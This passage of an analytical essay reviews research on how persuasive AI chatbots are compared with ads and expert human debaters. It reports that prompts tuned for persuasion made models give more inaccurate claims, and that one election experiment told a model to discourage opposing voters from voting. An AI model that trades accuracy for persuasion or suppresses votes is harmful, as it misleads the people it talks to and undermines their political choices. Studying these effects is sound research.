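| Above 0.3 | 0% | 0 | 70% | No level is enough |

A persuader with a trust level of 65% would get 60% of defendants convicted if reading took the judge no effort, and none if the judge's effort cost were 0.1. If the same holds for chatbots, an experiment with paid participants could miss a lack of trust that would keep a chatbot from persuading unpaid listeners.

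### Checking as a substitute for trust

Trust matters less if the persuader can stay silent but cannot lie. A prosecutor who can prove guilt will do so, and the judge will treat silence as a sign of innocence. The conviction rate is then 30% even if the prosecutor has not committed to any procedure, compared with zero if the prosecutor could freely invent reports.

Matysková (2018), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Information Acquisition*, studies listeners who can gather their own evidence. She finds that the persuader should leave them confident enough that they never do. In a simple version of the courtroom, suppose the judge can learn the truth with effort k. At 50% confidence the judge would gain a lot by checking, so a "guilty" report has to leave her at least 1 − k sure. Lowering k from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the required confidence from 60% to 80% and reduces the conviction rate from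 50% to 37.5%. A listener who could easily check therefore restrains the persuader without ever checking, provided the persuader expects her to do so whenever she isn't confident enough.

Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, show that a persuader who can run tests and hide the results may do as well as one bound to report everything. This holds if the persuader can always run at least one test and the listener has a response that the persuader dislikes, such as acquittal when the persuader is a prosecutor.

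In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) tested several of these predictions on 384 students at New York University. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earned $2 for guessing the color correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red. The sender first announced how the message would depend on the color, then saw the ball and could secretly change the plan. The change took effect with a probability that everyone knew. In some sessions senders could lie, and in others they could only tell the truth or say nothing.

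In the sessions where senders could lie and the announced plan applied 80% of the time, senders announced fairly informative plans, under which an ideal receiver's guesses would have had a correlation of 0.43 with the color of the ball. After seeing the ball, they switched to plans with a correlation of 0.02, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts the effect of more commitment, which led to more information when senders could lie and less when they could only keep quiet.

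The sizes of the effects matched the theory less well. Among senders who could lie, those with little commitment revealed more than the theory predicts, and those with a lot revealed less. Trust therefore had a more gradual effect than the sudden collapse in the theory. Fréchette and colleagues attribute part of this to senders who acted as if they had no commitment even when they did. Many receivers also failed to update by Bayes' rule, although they responded in the right direction to better information. Earlier experiments without commitment, which the paper reviews, found that receivers were too trusting of claims that might be lies and not suspicious enough of silence.

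### What happens when people are distracted

Psychologists have mostly studied people who are already listening. In *Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976), students heard either strong or easily rebutted arguments for raising their university's tuition by 20%. While listening, they recorded where an X flashed on a screen, and the researchers varied how often it flashed. The more distracted the students were, the more they agreed with the weak arguments and the less they agreed with the strong ones.

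Petty and colleagues propose that distraction interrupts whatever the listener would otherwise be thinking, which is mostly objections when the argument is weak and mostly approval when it is strong. The way researchers pick out "strong" arguments is circular, but that matters less here because the prediction is about how distraction changes an argument's effect, and the change went in opposite directions for weak and strong arguments.

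*The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1984) reports two experiments on how the number of arguments affects persuasion. In the first, students read three strong arguments, three weak ones, or all six. When the issue didn't affect them, students agreed most after reading all six. When it did affect them, six arguments worked no better than the three strong ones. In the second experiment, students read either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. The number of arguments mattered more when the issue had little relevance to the students, and their quality mattered more when it was highly relevant.

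Padding a case with weak arguments therefore seems to make it more persuasive to listeners with little at stake. Since language models can pad very easily, people who know they are talking to one ought to stop taking length as a sign of a strong case. We can't tell from these two experiments whether they do.

### Information overload

Information overload means that people decide worse when they get more information. Jacoby, Speller and Kohn (1974), in *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load*, asked people to choose among brands and varied the number of brands and the amount of information about each. They reported that people with more information felt more satisfied and certain but made poorer choices by their own stated preferences. Russo (1974) reanalyzed the results in *More Information Is Better* and concluded the opposite. The results are hard to interpret partly because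 adding brands lowers the chance of picking the best one at random, from a quarter with four brands to a twelfth with twelve. In a later experiment, *Information Load and Consumer Decision Making*, Malhotra (1982) found signs of overload once people had at least ten options or at least fifteen facts about each.

Large amounts of information thus seem to overload people, but these studies tested shopping decisions, not persuasion, and they don't show that the resulting mistakes favor whoever supplied the information. In Persson's model, from *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, a firm that has to disclose something unwelcome may bury it in other information, and competition for attention can leave consumers knowing less. In Jain and Whitmeyer's (2019) *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, by contrast, two competing persuaders both disclose everything. Their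 listener can filter the information at will, so extra material does no harm. Whether competition between chatbots would inform or overload people may depend on how well people can filter, which would have to be tested.

### Where economics and psychology disagree

The two traditions differ most over what inattentive people do. In the courtroom model, a judge who doesn't read the report acquits, so the persuader has to offer better information to keep her attention. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, cues can still win over people who aren't paying much attention, so a persuader could do well with a worse argument.

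I would expect both to be right at different stages, but that is a guess about people, not a result of either theory.

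## Paid conversations: how far models move opinions

In the largest study of paid conversations, chatbots moved listeners' opinions by an average of 9.4 scale points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 British political issues between December 2024 and May 2025. They count 76,977 participants, but these were 42,357 different people, many of whom took part more than once. All came from the survey site Prolific.

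The procedure was much the same as in that later contest, with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Listeners who initially disagreed with the model's position moved by 15.2 points.

### Conversation against a single message

Some listeners read a static message of 200 words instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved them by 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.60, an increase of 52%. (The paper gives GPT-4o's increase as 41%, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, so one of these figures may be a misprint.)

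A 200-word message, which takes about a minute to read, moved opinions about two-thirds as far as a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interaction, because a nine-minute conversation contains much more argument than 200 words. To isolate it, researchers would have to give some people a static message as long as a whole conversation.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the earlier research was smaller. A three-point gain is easy to miss in a small sample, so the two results may not conflict.

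One month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. The models spanned more than four tenfold increases, so the trend implies a difference of over six points between the smallest and the largest. If the trend continued, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the best models of early 2025 would be only about 3.2 points more persuasive than they were. Among commercial models alone, the trend was too weak to distinguish from zero, perhaps because each company post-trains its models differently.

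**Post-training.** Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. The version from March 2025 moved opinions by 3.50 points more than the one from August 2024, although the two were thought to be the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. One method taught a model to imitate earlier conversations that had been persuasive. The other used a second model to predict which of several draft replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. The researchers then randomly assigned new listeners to versions with and without the extra training. Imitation made no clear difference. Choosing among drafts added 2.32 points to open models (ones that anyone can download and modify), which had started at 7.3, but only 0.63 points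 to commercial models, which had started at 9.8. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that this second method raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, which is probably where the paper's headline gain of 51% comes from. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, which only instructed the model to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.34 points. The information prompt, which asked for plenty of facts and evidence, produced 10.60 points, or 27% more. Two techniques from research on human persuaders did worse than the basic prompt. These were deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's views before arguing, and moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values.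 Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these techniques may be weaker only when an AI uses them, for example because people see it as less empathetic.

**Personalization.** Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5, and never more than one point with any method. They gave models the listener's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also details such as age and party. Salvi and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, gave a plausible reason to expect more. Campaigns that tailor messages have to profile each person and write for them, and they usually can't hold a conversation, but language models could remove both limits.

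That result measures only the benefit of giving a model information about the listener in advance. Any chatbot can respond to what the listener has just typed, so the "non-personalized" conversations were already partly tailored. A persuader who buys data about voters may therefore gain little over one who asks them what they think.

### More claims, less accuracy

The most persuasive prompts also led models to make more fact-checkable claims. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. The researchers estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasive effects between all the conditions they tested. As in their later study, the experiments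 did not vary the number of claims alone, so they don't prove that the claims caused the persuasion.

An AI fact-checker with web search rated 81% of the 466,769 claims as more accurate than inaccurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The information prompt reduced the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Across all prompts, that version's share was about 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's.

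False claims may be more persuasive, or a model that has to keep producing claims may run out of true ones. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports that David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects the second explanation. The researchers tested whether false claims persuade better by telling one Llama model to use made-up information. It did not become more persuasive, but the test was weak because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. There is better evidence from a comparison of all the conditions, which found that among those with the same total number of claims, the ones with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

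Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most effective model, prompt and training. The 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study.

### Three national elections

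Opinions about very well-known politicians are harder to change. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Participants first named the policy issue or personal quality in a candidate that mattered most to them, then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that these exchanges took about six minutes. The model had information on whom each participant planned to vote for. The researchers also instructed it to make the other candidate's supporters less likely to vote, so they explained the experiment to participants before election day.

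The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. Conversations about policy moved voters more than conversations about character. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris that day was 3.06 percentage points higher among those who had talked to the pro-Harris model than among those who had talked to the pro-Trump one.

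Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift as about four times the effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Lin and colleagues themselves write that their effects were not much larger than those of traditional advertisements, particularly in the US. Both descriptions can be right, because the advertisements' effect was so small that a shift four times as large is still small.

The effects were much larger in experiments on the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections, which had 1,530 and 2,118 participants. Models moved opposing voters' attitudes and stated votes by about 10 points. These figures compare answers before and after the conversation, so they may include some of the usual drift from extreme answers toward milder ones. Drift can't explain the whole effect, though, because the same model moved people less when the researchers told it not to use facts.

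Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. In another of their experiments, 501 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics, and opinions moved by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on the group. This supports their explanation, because it shows that Americans are not unusually hard to persuade on every topic. But the referees also raised the possibility that persuasion works differently in two-party and multi-party systems, and a comparison of three countries can't settle that.

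About a third of the American effect remained after more than a month, which is close to the British result. In Hackenburg and colleagues' later study, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months. The studies covered different topics and models, but together they suggest that most of the effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

To find out why the models were persuasive, Lin and colleagues removed one part of their approach at a time. Models that weren't allowed to use facts and evidence mostly told stories instead, and they were much less persuasive in both Canada and Poland. Polish participants moved about as far when the model was told not to personalize its arguments, and also when it was given no advice on how to persuade. The advice to be polite, use analogies and address concerns therefore seems to have added little to what the model already did.

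Some of the persuasion lost in the test without facts may have come from making the model a worse conversationalist, rather than from removing the facts. One referee called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing" because it banned rationality, critical thinking and alternative explanations as well as facts, while still asking the model to discuss the candidate's qualifications.

It is also unclear whether participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They did according to a press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). But in the methods text they showed their referees, Lin and colleagues say they told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental, and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. Participants who believed this had less reason to doubt the model than voters would have to doubt a campaign's chatbot. The measured effects may therefore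 be larger than a campaign could achieve if it were open about its aims.

### Newer models against campaign advertisements

Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven newer models on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. They covered only two issues, in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants and a $15 minimum wage, but the August experiment also included a real campaign advertisement about tuition.

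The models raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement. Their individual effects ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. On the minimum wage, the models increased opposition by 13.6 percentage points, compared with an adjusted figure of 5.9 for the advertisement.

In November, the chatbot always argued against what the participant believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). All the models were more persuasive when arguing for the two policies than against them. They may argue better for liberal positions, or the policies' opponents, who were the only people to hear the case in favor, may have been easier to persuade than the supporters.

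Claude came first in both experiments, but Grok did not always come last. In August, GPT-4.1 changed slightly fewer people's views on the minimum wage than Grok did. The differences between neighboring models were often small relative to the uncertainty, and other studies have not found a clear ranking, so the evidence that current models can persuade is much stronger than the evidence about which persuades best. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between the three models they used in Canada or the two in Poland. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people had ten-minute conversations with one of six models, and the models did not differ significantly in how much they changed beliefs. Participants did rate some models' conversations quite differently from others', which is another reason not to judge persuasiveness by people's impressions.

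### Does it help to ask for facts?

Chen, Kalla and Le used exactly the same information prompt as Hackenburg and colleagues, but averaged across models, it did no better than a plain request to persuade. Its effect differed greatly between models. The table shows how many percentage points each prompt added to the share of people who agreed with the chatbot.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Difference |
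|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (August) | 17.1 | 12.7 | −4.4 |
| GPT-5 (November) | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (August) | 18.5 | 19.2 | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (November) | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (August) | 16.4 | 18.2 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3 (November) | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 14.8 | 15.6 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |

GPT-5 had the largest effect of any model in the table with the plain prompt, but one of the smallest with the information prompt. The clearest result is that the information prompt made GPT-5 less persuasive, since the gains for Claude and Grok are small enough to be chance.

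Chen, Kalla and Le suggest that the studies' results differ partly because they tested different models. But the two models that gained most from the information prompt in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, were also from OpenAI. If the choice of model explains the difference, something must have changed between GPT versions.

They also suggest that Lin and colleagues asked a different question. Taking facts away from a model doesn't show the effect of prompting it to use more. I find this suggestion the more helpful one because it makes most of the results compatible. Facts may matter a great deal, but models may already use enough of them when asked only to persuade. That would also explain why Lin and colleagues' model did about as well in Poland without any advice.

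The choice of issues may also contribute. Many of the 707 British issues were probably unfamiliar to listeners, so a new fact could make a difference, whereas Americans have argued about immigration and the minimum wage for years. The studies also measured different things, and a few extra facts might move many people by a few scale points without moving many from opposition to support. These explanations could account for a missing benefit, but not for GPT-5 losing almost half its effect.

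The transcripts suggest a possible reason for that loss. Chen, Kalla and Le had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Calls to action, such as asking the listener to phone a state representative, were most strongly associated with changed opinions, and GPT-5 with the plain prompt used them unusually often. Naming sources and giving numbers were not clearly associated with changed opinions. The information prompt may therefore have made GPT-5 less persuasive by leading it to use fewer calls to action. However, a chatbot might ask people to sign a petition mainly when they already seem to agree, in which case the request would follow the change in opinion rather than cause it. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some models to make such requests and others not to.

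Until someone does that, the safest conclusion is that a persuader does worse without facts, but asking a capable model for even more facts may or may not help.

### Why earlier studies found no advantage over humans

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between models and humans from seven studies with 17,422 participants. It found almost no average difference in persuasiveness. Models were ahead by 0.02 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out people's answers are), with an uncertainty range from 0.05 in favor of humans to 0.09 in favor of models.

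This evidence describes an earlier period, since the search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and none used a model newer than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Seven comparisons tested single written messages, so the model could not respond to objections. Two measured only how persuasive people thought a text was. Salvi and colleagues' debates with GPT-4 supplied two comparisons of 300 participants each, and the model had personal information about its opponent in only one of them.

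The average also combines quite different results. Chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between the comparisons. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, format and topic together, models did much better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages. But they fitted six numbers to 12 results, which makes it easy to find patterns that aren't there. The same analysis ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

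The later experiments give better evidence that live conversation helps, because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to a conversation or a message. Newer models also probably persuade better than older ones. In Chen and colleagues' earlier research, chatbots and advertisements performed about equally on the tuition policy, but the August 2025 models clearly beat the advertisement.

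Some of that improvement may come from the later chatbots writing more, rather than from better arguments. They wrote a median of 614 words per conversation in August and 757 in November, compared with 258 for the earlier chatbot, which had to keep its replies short. If length helps, an older model allowed to write more might have done better too.

### What payment hides

Hackenburg and colleagues paid listeners a fixed fee that they could collect after two turns, but listeners stayed for seven on average. People who earn money on survey sites lose time by talking longer than they need to, so this is some evidence that people find these conversations worth continuing once they have started. It doesn't show how many would start one without pay. Lin and colleagues expect that getting people to start will be a major challenge for campaigns, especially with the other side's supporters, whose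 opinions moved most in their study.

Payment also changes who takes part. Lin and colleagues found smaller effects among people who were more involved in politics and larger effects among those who trusted AI more. Both groups would probably be overrepresented among people who chose to discuss politics with a chatbot. Because these differences have opposite effects, we can't tell from paid samples whether models would persuade such people more or less than paid participants.

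The training methods have the same limitation. The model that chose among draft replies was trained on conversations with paid listeners, so it learned what persuades people who stay but had little opportunity to learn which replies make an unpaid reader close the window. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the long, dense conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to achieve outside a survey.

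This could even mean that static messages shift more opinion in total than conversations do. GPT-4o's conversations moved paid listeners about one and a half times as far as its 200-word message. If people responded the same way without pay, the message would shift more opinion overall once it had more than one and a half readers for every chatbot conversation. A text that takes a minute to read might well have ten.

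## Contests between models and expert human persuaders

In 2019, IBM's debating system, Project Debater, argued for subsidizing preschool against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, and lost. *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, an essay by a former competitive debater, reports that audience support for subsidies fell from 79% to 62% during the debate, while opposition rose from 13% to 30%. The essayist thought Natarajan used fewer facts but framed and organized them better. The audience still found the machine's content more enriching, by 58% to 20%. The result is weak evidence because it comes from one audience without a control group. Natarajan also had more people to win over, since the machine's side started with about six times as many supporters as his.

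General-purpose models have since beaten debaters of that standard, though in typed conversations rather than on stage. The evidence comes from the first three studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026.

### How the contests worked

Human persuaders logged in to a purpose-built website during four-hour windows. As each listener arrived, software randomly assigned them to a model, to a human who was online, or to the neutral chat, so models and humans drew their listeners from the same pool at the same times of day. Listener and partner took strict turns, and listeners didn't know whether their partner was a model or a human.

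The conversations covered ten positions on UK policy, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and letting in more immigrants. Each position included its main drawback (more immigration "even if it puts a strain on public services", for example), so listeners saw an objection from the start. The debaters voted for the ten positions they expected to argue best, and all the other persuaders had to use the same list. The models got the information prompt.

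The models faced five classes of human persuader. The last column of the table gives each class's persuasive effect in scale points, compared with the neutral chat.

| Persuaders | People | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 |
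| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of practice | 9.7 |

The coached debaters were members of the original 56 who came back for Study 2, so their preparation includes what they had done before.

On top of hourly pay, the best performers among the random laypeople could earn a £10 bonus. Every other group competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged between £8 and £10 and would have been £15 for someone exactly as persuasive as the AI.

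The tournament winners came from a four-round contest in which 1,154 ordinary people on Prolific held 9,475 conversations. Roughly the top tenth were invited to Study 1. This method selects partly for luck, because a persuader who happens to draw agreeable listeners looks skilled. But luck doesn't carry over to new listeners, and the winners then moved new listeners 2.5 points further than random laypeople did. Some of the gain may have come from practice and better pay.

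All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They did no better than the tournament winners, possibly because their experience was in talking rather than typing. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that humans might do better by voice or in person, but they cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, so any advantage may be small.

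### The size of the advantage

The models' average effect across the three studies was about 12.9 points. This put them 8.2 points ahead of random laypeople, 5.6 ahead of tournament winners, 5.9 ahead of canvassers and 4.6 ahead of elite debaters.

The paper also gives the models' margin over elite debaters as 6.0 points. The 4.6-point figure compares the debaters with the models' average across all three studies, while the 6.0-point figure compares them with the models they competed against in Study 1, which did somewhat better than that average. The 6.0-point figure is the better measure of how far the models beat these particular debaters, because random assignment made the two groups of listeners in Study 1 comparable, whereas the listeners and some of the models changed between studies.

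By the same reasoning, the models' margin over canvassers is probably smaller than it appears. The models averaged 13.9 points in Studies 1 and 2, about a point more than their average with Study 3 included. So they probably did less well in Study 3, where the canvassers competed, and the margin within that study may be below 5.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues report no meaningful differences between the studies, and the models still beat the canvassers.

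No individual human outperformed the models either. Across 318 estimates for single persuaders in Studies 1 and 2, the highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each debater had only about 20 conversations per study. With so little data, the statistical method pulls each person's estimate toward the average for their class, which makes outliers rare. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 scored above the models by more than the usual threshold for chance, but about 16 would have done so by chance if every human had been exactly as good as the models. Some people may be able to beat these models, but these results contain no evidence of one.

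The advantage held on all ten issues, ranging from 3.0 to 9.6 points. It was larger among listeners who initially disagreed (8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, against 3.7 at the 75th), probably in part because their agreement could rise further. It was also a little larger among those who knew less about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4). This makes sense if the models won by supplying facts, since a fact is more likely to be new to someone who knows less.

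Most of the models' advantage disappeared with time. By the follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, reducing the models' lead from 5.6 points to 1.5. The models kept about 15% of their effect and the humans about 5%, but this is weak evidence that persuasion by AI lasts longer. If the humans had also kept 15%, their remaining effect would have been 1.1 points instead of 0.4, and a difference of 0.7 points is small compared with the uncertainty in these studies.

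### Coaching the debaters

Chess and Go players have learned from programs that beat them, so debaters might too. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the 43 returning debaters a coaching tool for two four-hour sessions. The debaters could use it to argue with the AI and read its prompt. They could also review their own conversations, see how far each one had moved the listener, and ask at any point what the AI would have written instead.

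The debaters started to write more like the AI. Their messages became 19% longer and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (plausible range −0.5 to +2.5).

The models' lead over debaters fell from 6.0 to 4.1 points after the debaters received coaching. The debaters' own improvement accounts for only about half of that 1.9-point drop. The rest reflects differences between the two studies, such as which debaters returned and how well the models did.

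The debaters' 54% gain in claims amounted to only about 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which implies that they went from roughly 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The models made about 37. Eight hours with a coaching tool can't close a gap that large, because typing speed limits how many claims a person can make.

### Slowing the models down

In Study 2, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tried the reverse, adding a version of the AI that had to match the length and pace of the debaters' replies in Study 1. Those replies had been 54 words long and had taken about 95 seconds, while the models had written 294 words almost at once.

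The delay was easy to impose. Software held back each reply for a randomly varying time that averaged about 92 seconds. Length was harder, because models follow word limits only loosely, and some kept overshooting while others wrote too little. So the researchers gave up on matching every message and aimed for the right average over the whole study, which they set at 51 words. Each day they gave each model a new target:

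today's target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the desired average length, M is the model's average length so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. Suppose a model had averaged 60 words over the first half of the study. Its next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words. Averaging 42 words over the second half would bring its overall average to 51.

Listeners in Study 2 were then randomly matched with a limited model, an ordinary model or a coached debater. The ordinary models beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points and the limited models by 4.2. The difference between the limited models and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to +1.6.

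In an essay, the former debater calls this a more mixed picture and says that it mostly depends on what counts as a fair comparison. The ordinary model is the relevant one for a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a team of volunteers, since no campaign would slow its chatbot down on purpose. The limited version is more useful for judging skill. Its results suggest that, per word, these models argued about as well as very good debaters who had just had extra training.

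### What the listener's time went on

The limit changed how listeners spent their time as well as how much text they got. Assume a listener reads 240 words a minute, a typical adult speed, and a conversation lasts seven turns, the median for conversations with a persuader.

| | Ordinary model | Limited model |
|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 294 | 51 |
| Reading time per reply | 74 seconds | 13 seconds |
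| Waiting time per reply | Under 1 second | 92 seconds |
| Reading over seven turns | 8.6 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Waiting over seven turns | Almost none | 10.7 minutes |

The median conversation took 14 minutes, or two minutes per turn, so a listener with an ordinary model had time to read each reply in full and type an answer. With the limited model, the listener would have spent most of the conversation waiting. By this estimate, the limited model took up about 12 minutes of the listener's time, compared with 9 for the ordinary one, before any typing, and delivered about a sixth as much text.

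The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't separate their effects. Long waits may bore listeners or give them time to think of objections. They may also make listeners more likely to think they are talking to a person, and listeners did rate the limited models 7.5 points higher for seeming human. Separating the effects would require testing a model that writes short replies immediately and another that writes long ones slowly. The short, immediate version would also be the most informative about real use, because a busy reader would probably prefer it to either of the versions tested.

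### Do more claims explain the advantage?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the models won because they fitted more information into a conversation. The limit cut the number of fact-checkable claims from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned also fell by nearly 12 points each, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only 6 to 7. Across the groups of persuaders in Studies 1 and 2, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

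The researchers plotted the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 claims to 20 counts the same as going from 20 to 40. Going from 12 to 37 is about 1.6 doublings. If having fewer claims explains the whole 4.2-point drop under the limit, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. This is only a rough illustration, because two groups of conversations can't establish the shape of the relationship, and nobody assigned the number of claims at random.

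The same calculation can be done for the paper's other comparisons, using the estimate that debaters made about 3 claims before coaching and 4.6 after.

| Comparison | Claims | Doublings | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before and after coaching | 3 → 4.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Coached debaters and limited models | 4.6 → 12 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Limited and ordinary models | 12 → 37 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
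| Debaters and ordinary models in Study 1 | 3 → 37 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 1.7 |

The second row is a problem for the explanation. The limited models wrote about as much as the coached debaters and took about as long, but made more than twice as many checkable claims. If the number of claims mattered most, the models should have won by two or three points, but the plausible range rules out a lead of more than about 1.6. Either the debaters compensated for making fewer claims, for example by choosing better arguments, or the amount of argument matters more than the number of checkable claims in it.

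The paper's own regression, which adjusts for the number of claims in a conversation, weakly supports the same conclusion. It found no clear difference between humans and models when the limited models were excluded. With those models included, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive for the same number of claims, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). This adjustment can mislead because interested listeners may stay longer, and so hear more claims, and may also be easier to persuade.

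*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) comes closer to separating length from facts. The researchers asked 1,290 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their belief from 0 to 100, then had GPT-4 argue against it. In the ordinary version, the model used 1,226 words and 26.2 claims. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a version that told the model to be as brief as possible while still being persuasive, which cut this to 588 words and 17.7 claims. Others got a version in which the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning, and there it used 829 words but only 7.1 claims.

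Halving the length did not noticeably weaken the effect. Removing the facts weakened it substantially, even though that version produced more text than the brief one. In this setting, extra words alone added little to the effect. This supports Hackenburg and colleagues' emphasis on information, although the version without facts had also lost its reasoning.

The two studies' numbers are also compatible. Going from 26.2 claims to 17.7 is a little over half a doubling, so at 2.6 points per doubling it would reduce the effect by about 1.5 points. Costello and colleagues designed their study to detect a halving of the effect and could easily have missed a reduction that small. In a second experiment, they found that a single message tailored to the participant's stated reasons worked about as well as a conversation. Conversation may therefore matter mainly because it reveals what the listener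 thinks. They conclude that humans might do as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence, as the tie in Study 2 would also suggest.

Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* argues that models won through range of knowledge and speed, and that they are likely to become even more persuasive because both are improving. But faster replies would add almost nothing, because the models already respond in under a second and the listener is now the slow part of the conversation. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points and length grows in proportion, going from 37 claims to 74 would raise the effect from 13.9 points to 16.5 and the reading time from about 9 minutes to 17. Better-chosen claims could still increase the effect without adding reading time.

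By the same arithmetic, a persuader with unpaid listeners should probably write less. Halving the number of claims and the length would reduce the effect from 13.9 points to 11.3, about 81% of the original. The shorter version would have a larger total effect if it attracted a quarter more listeners.

### A quiz with money at stake

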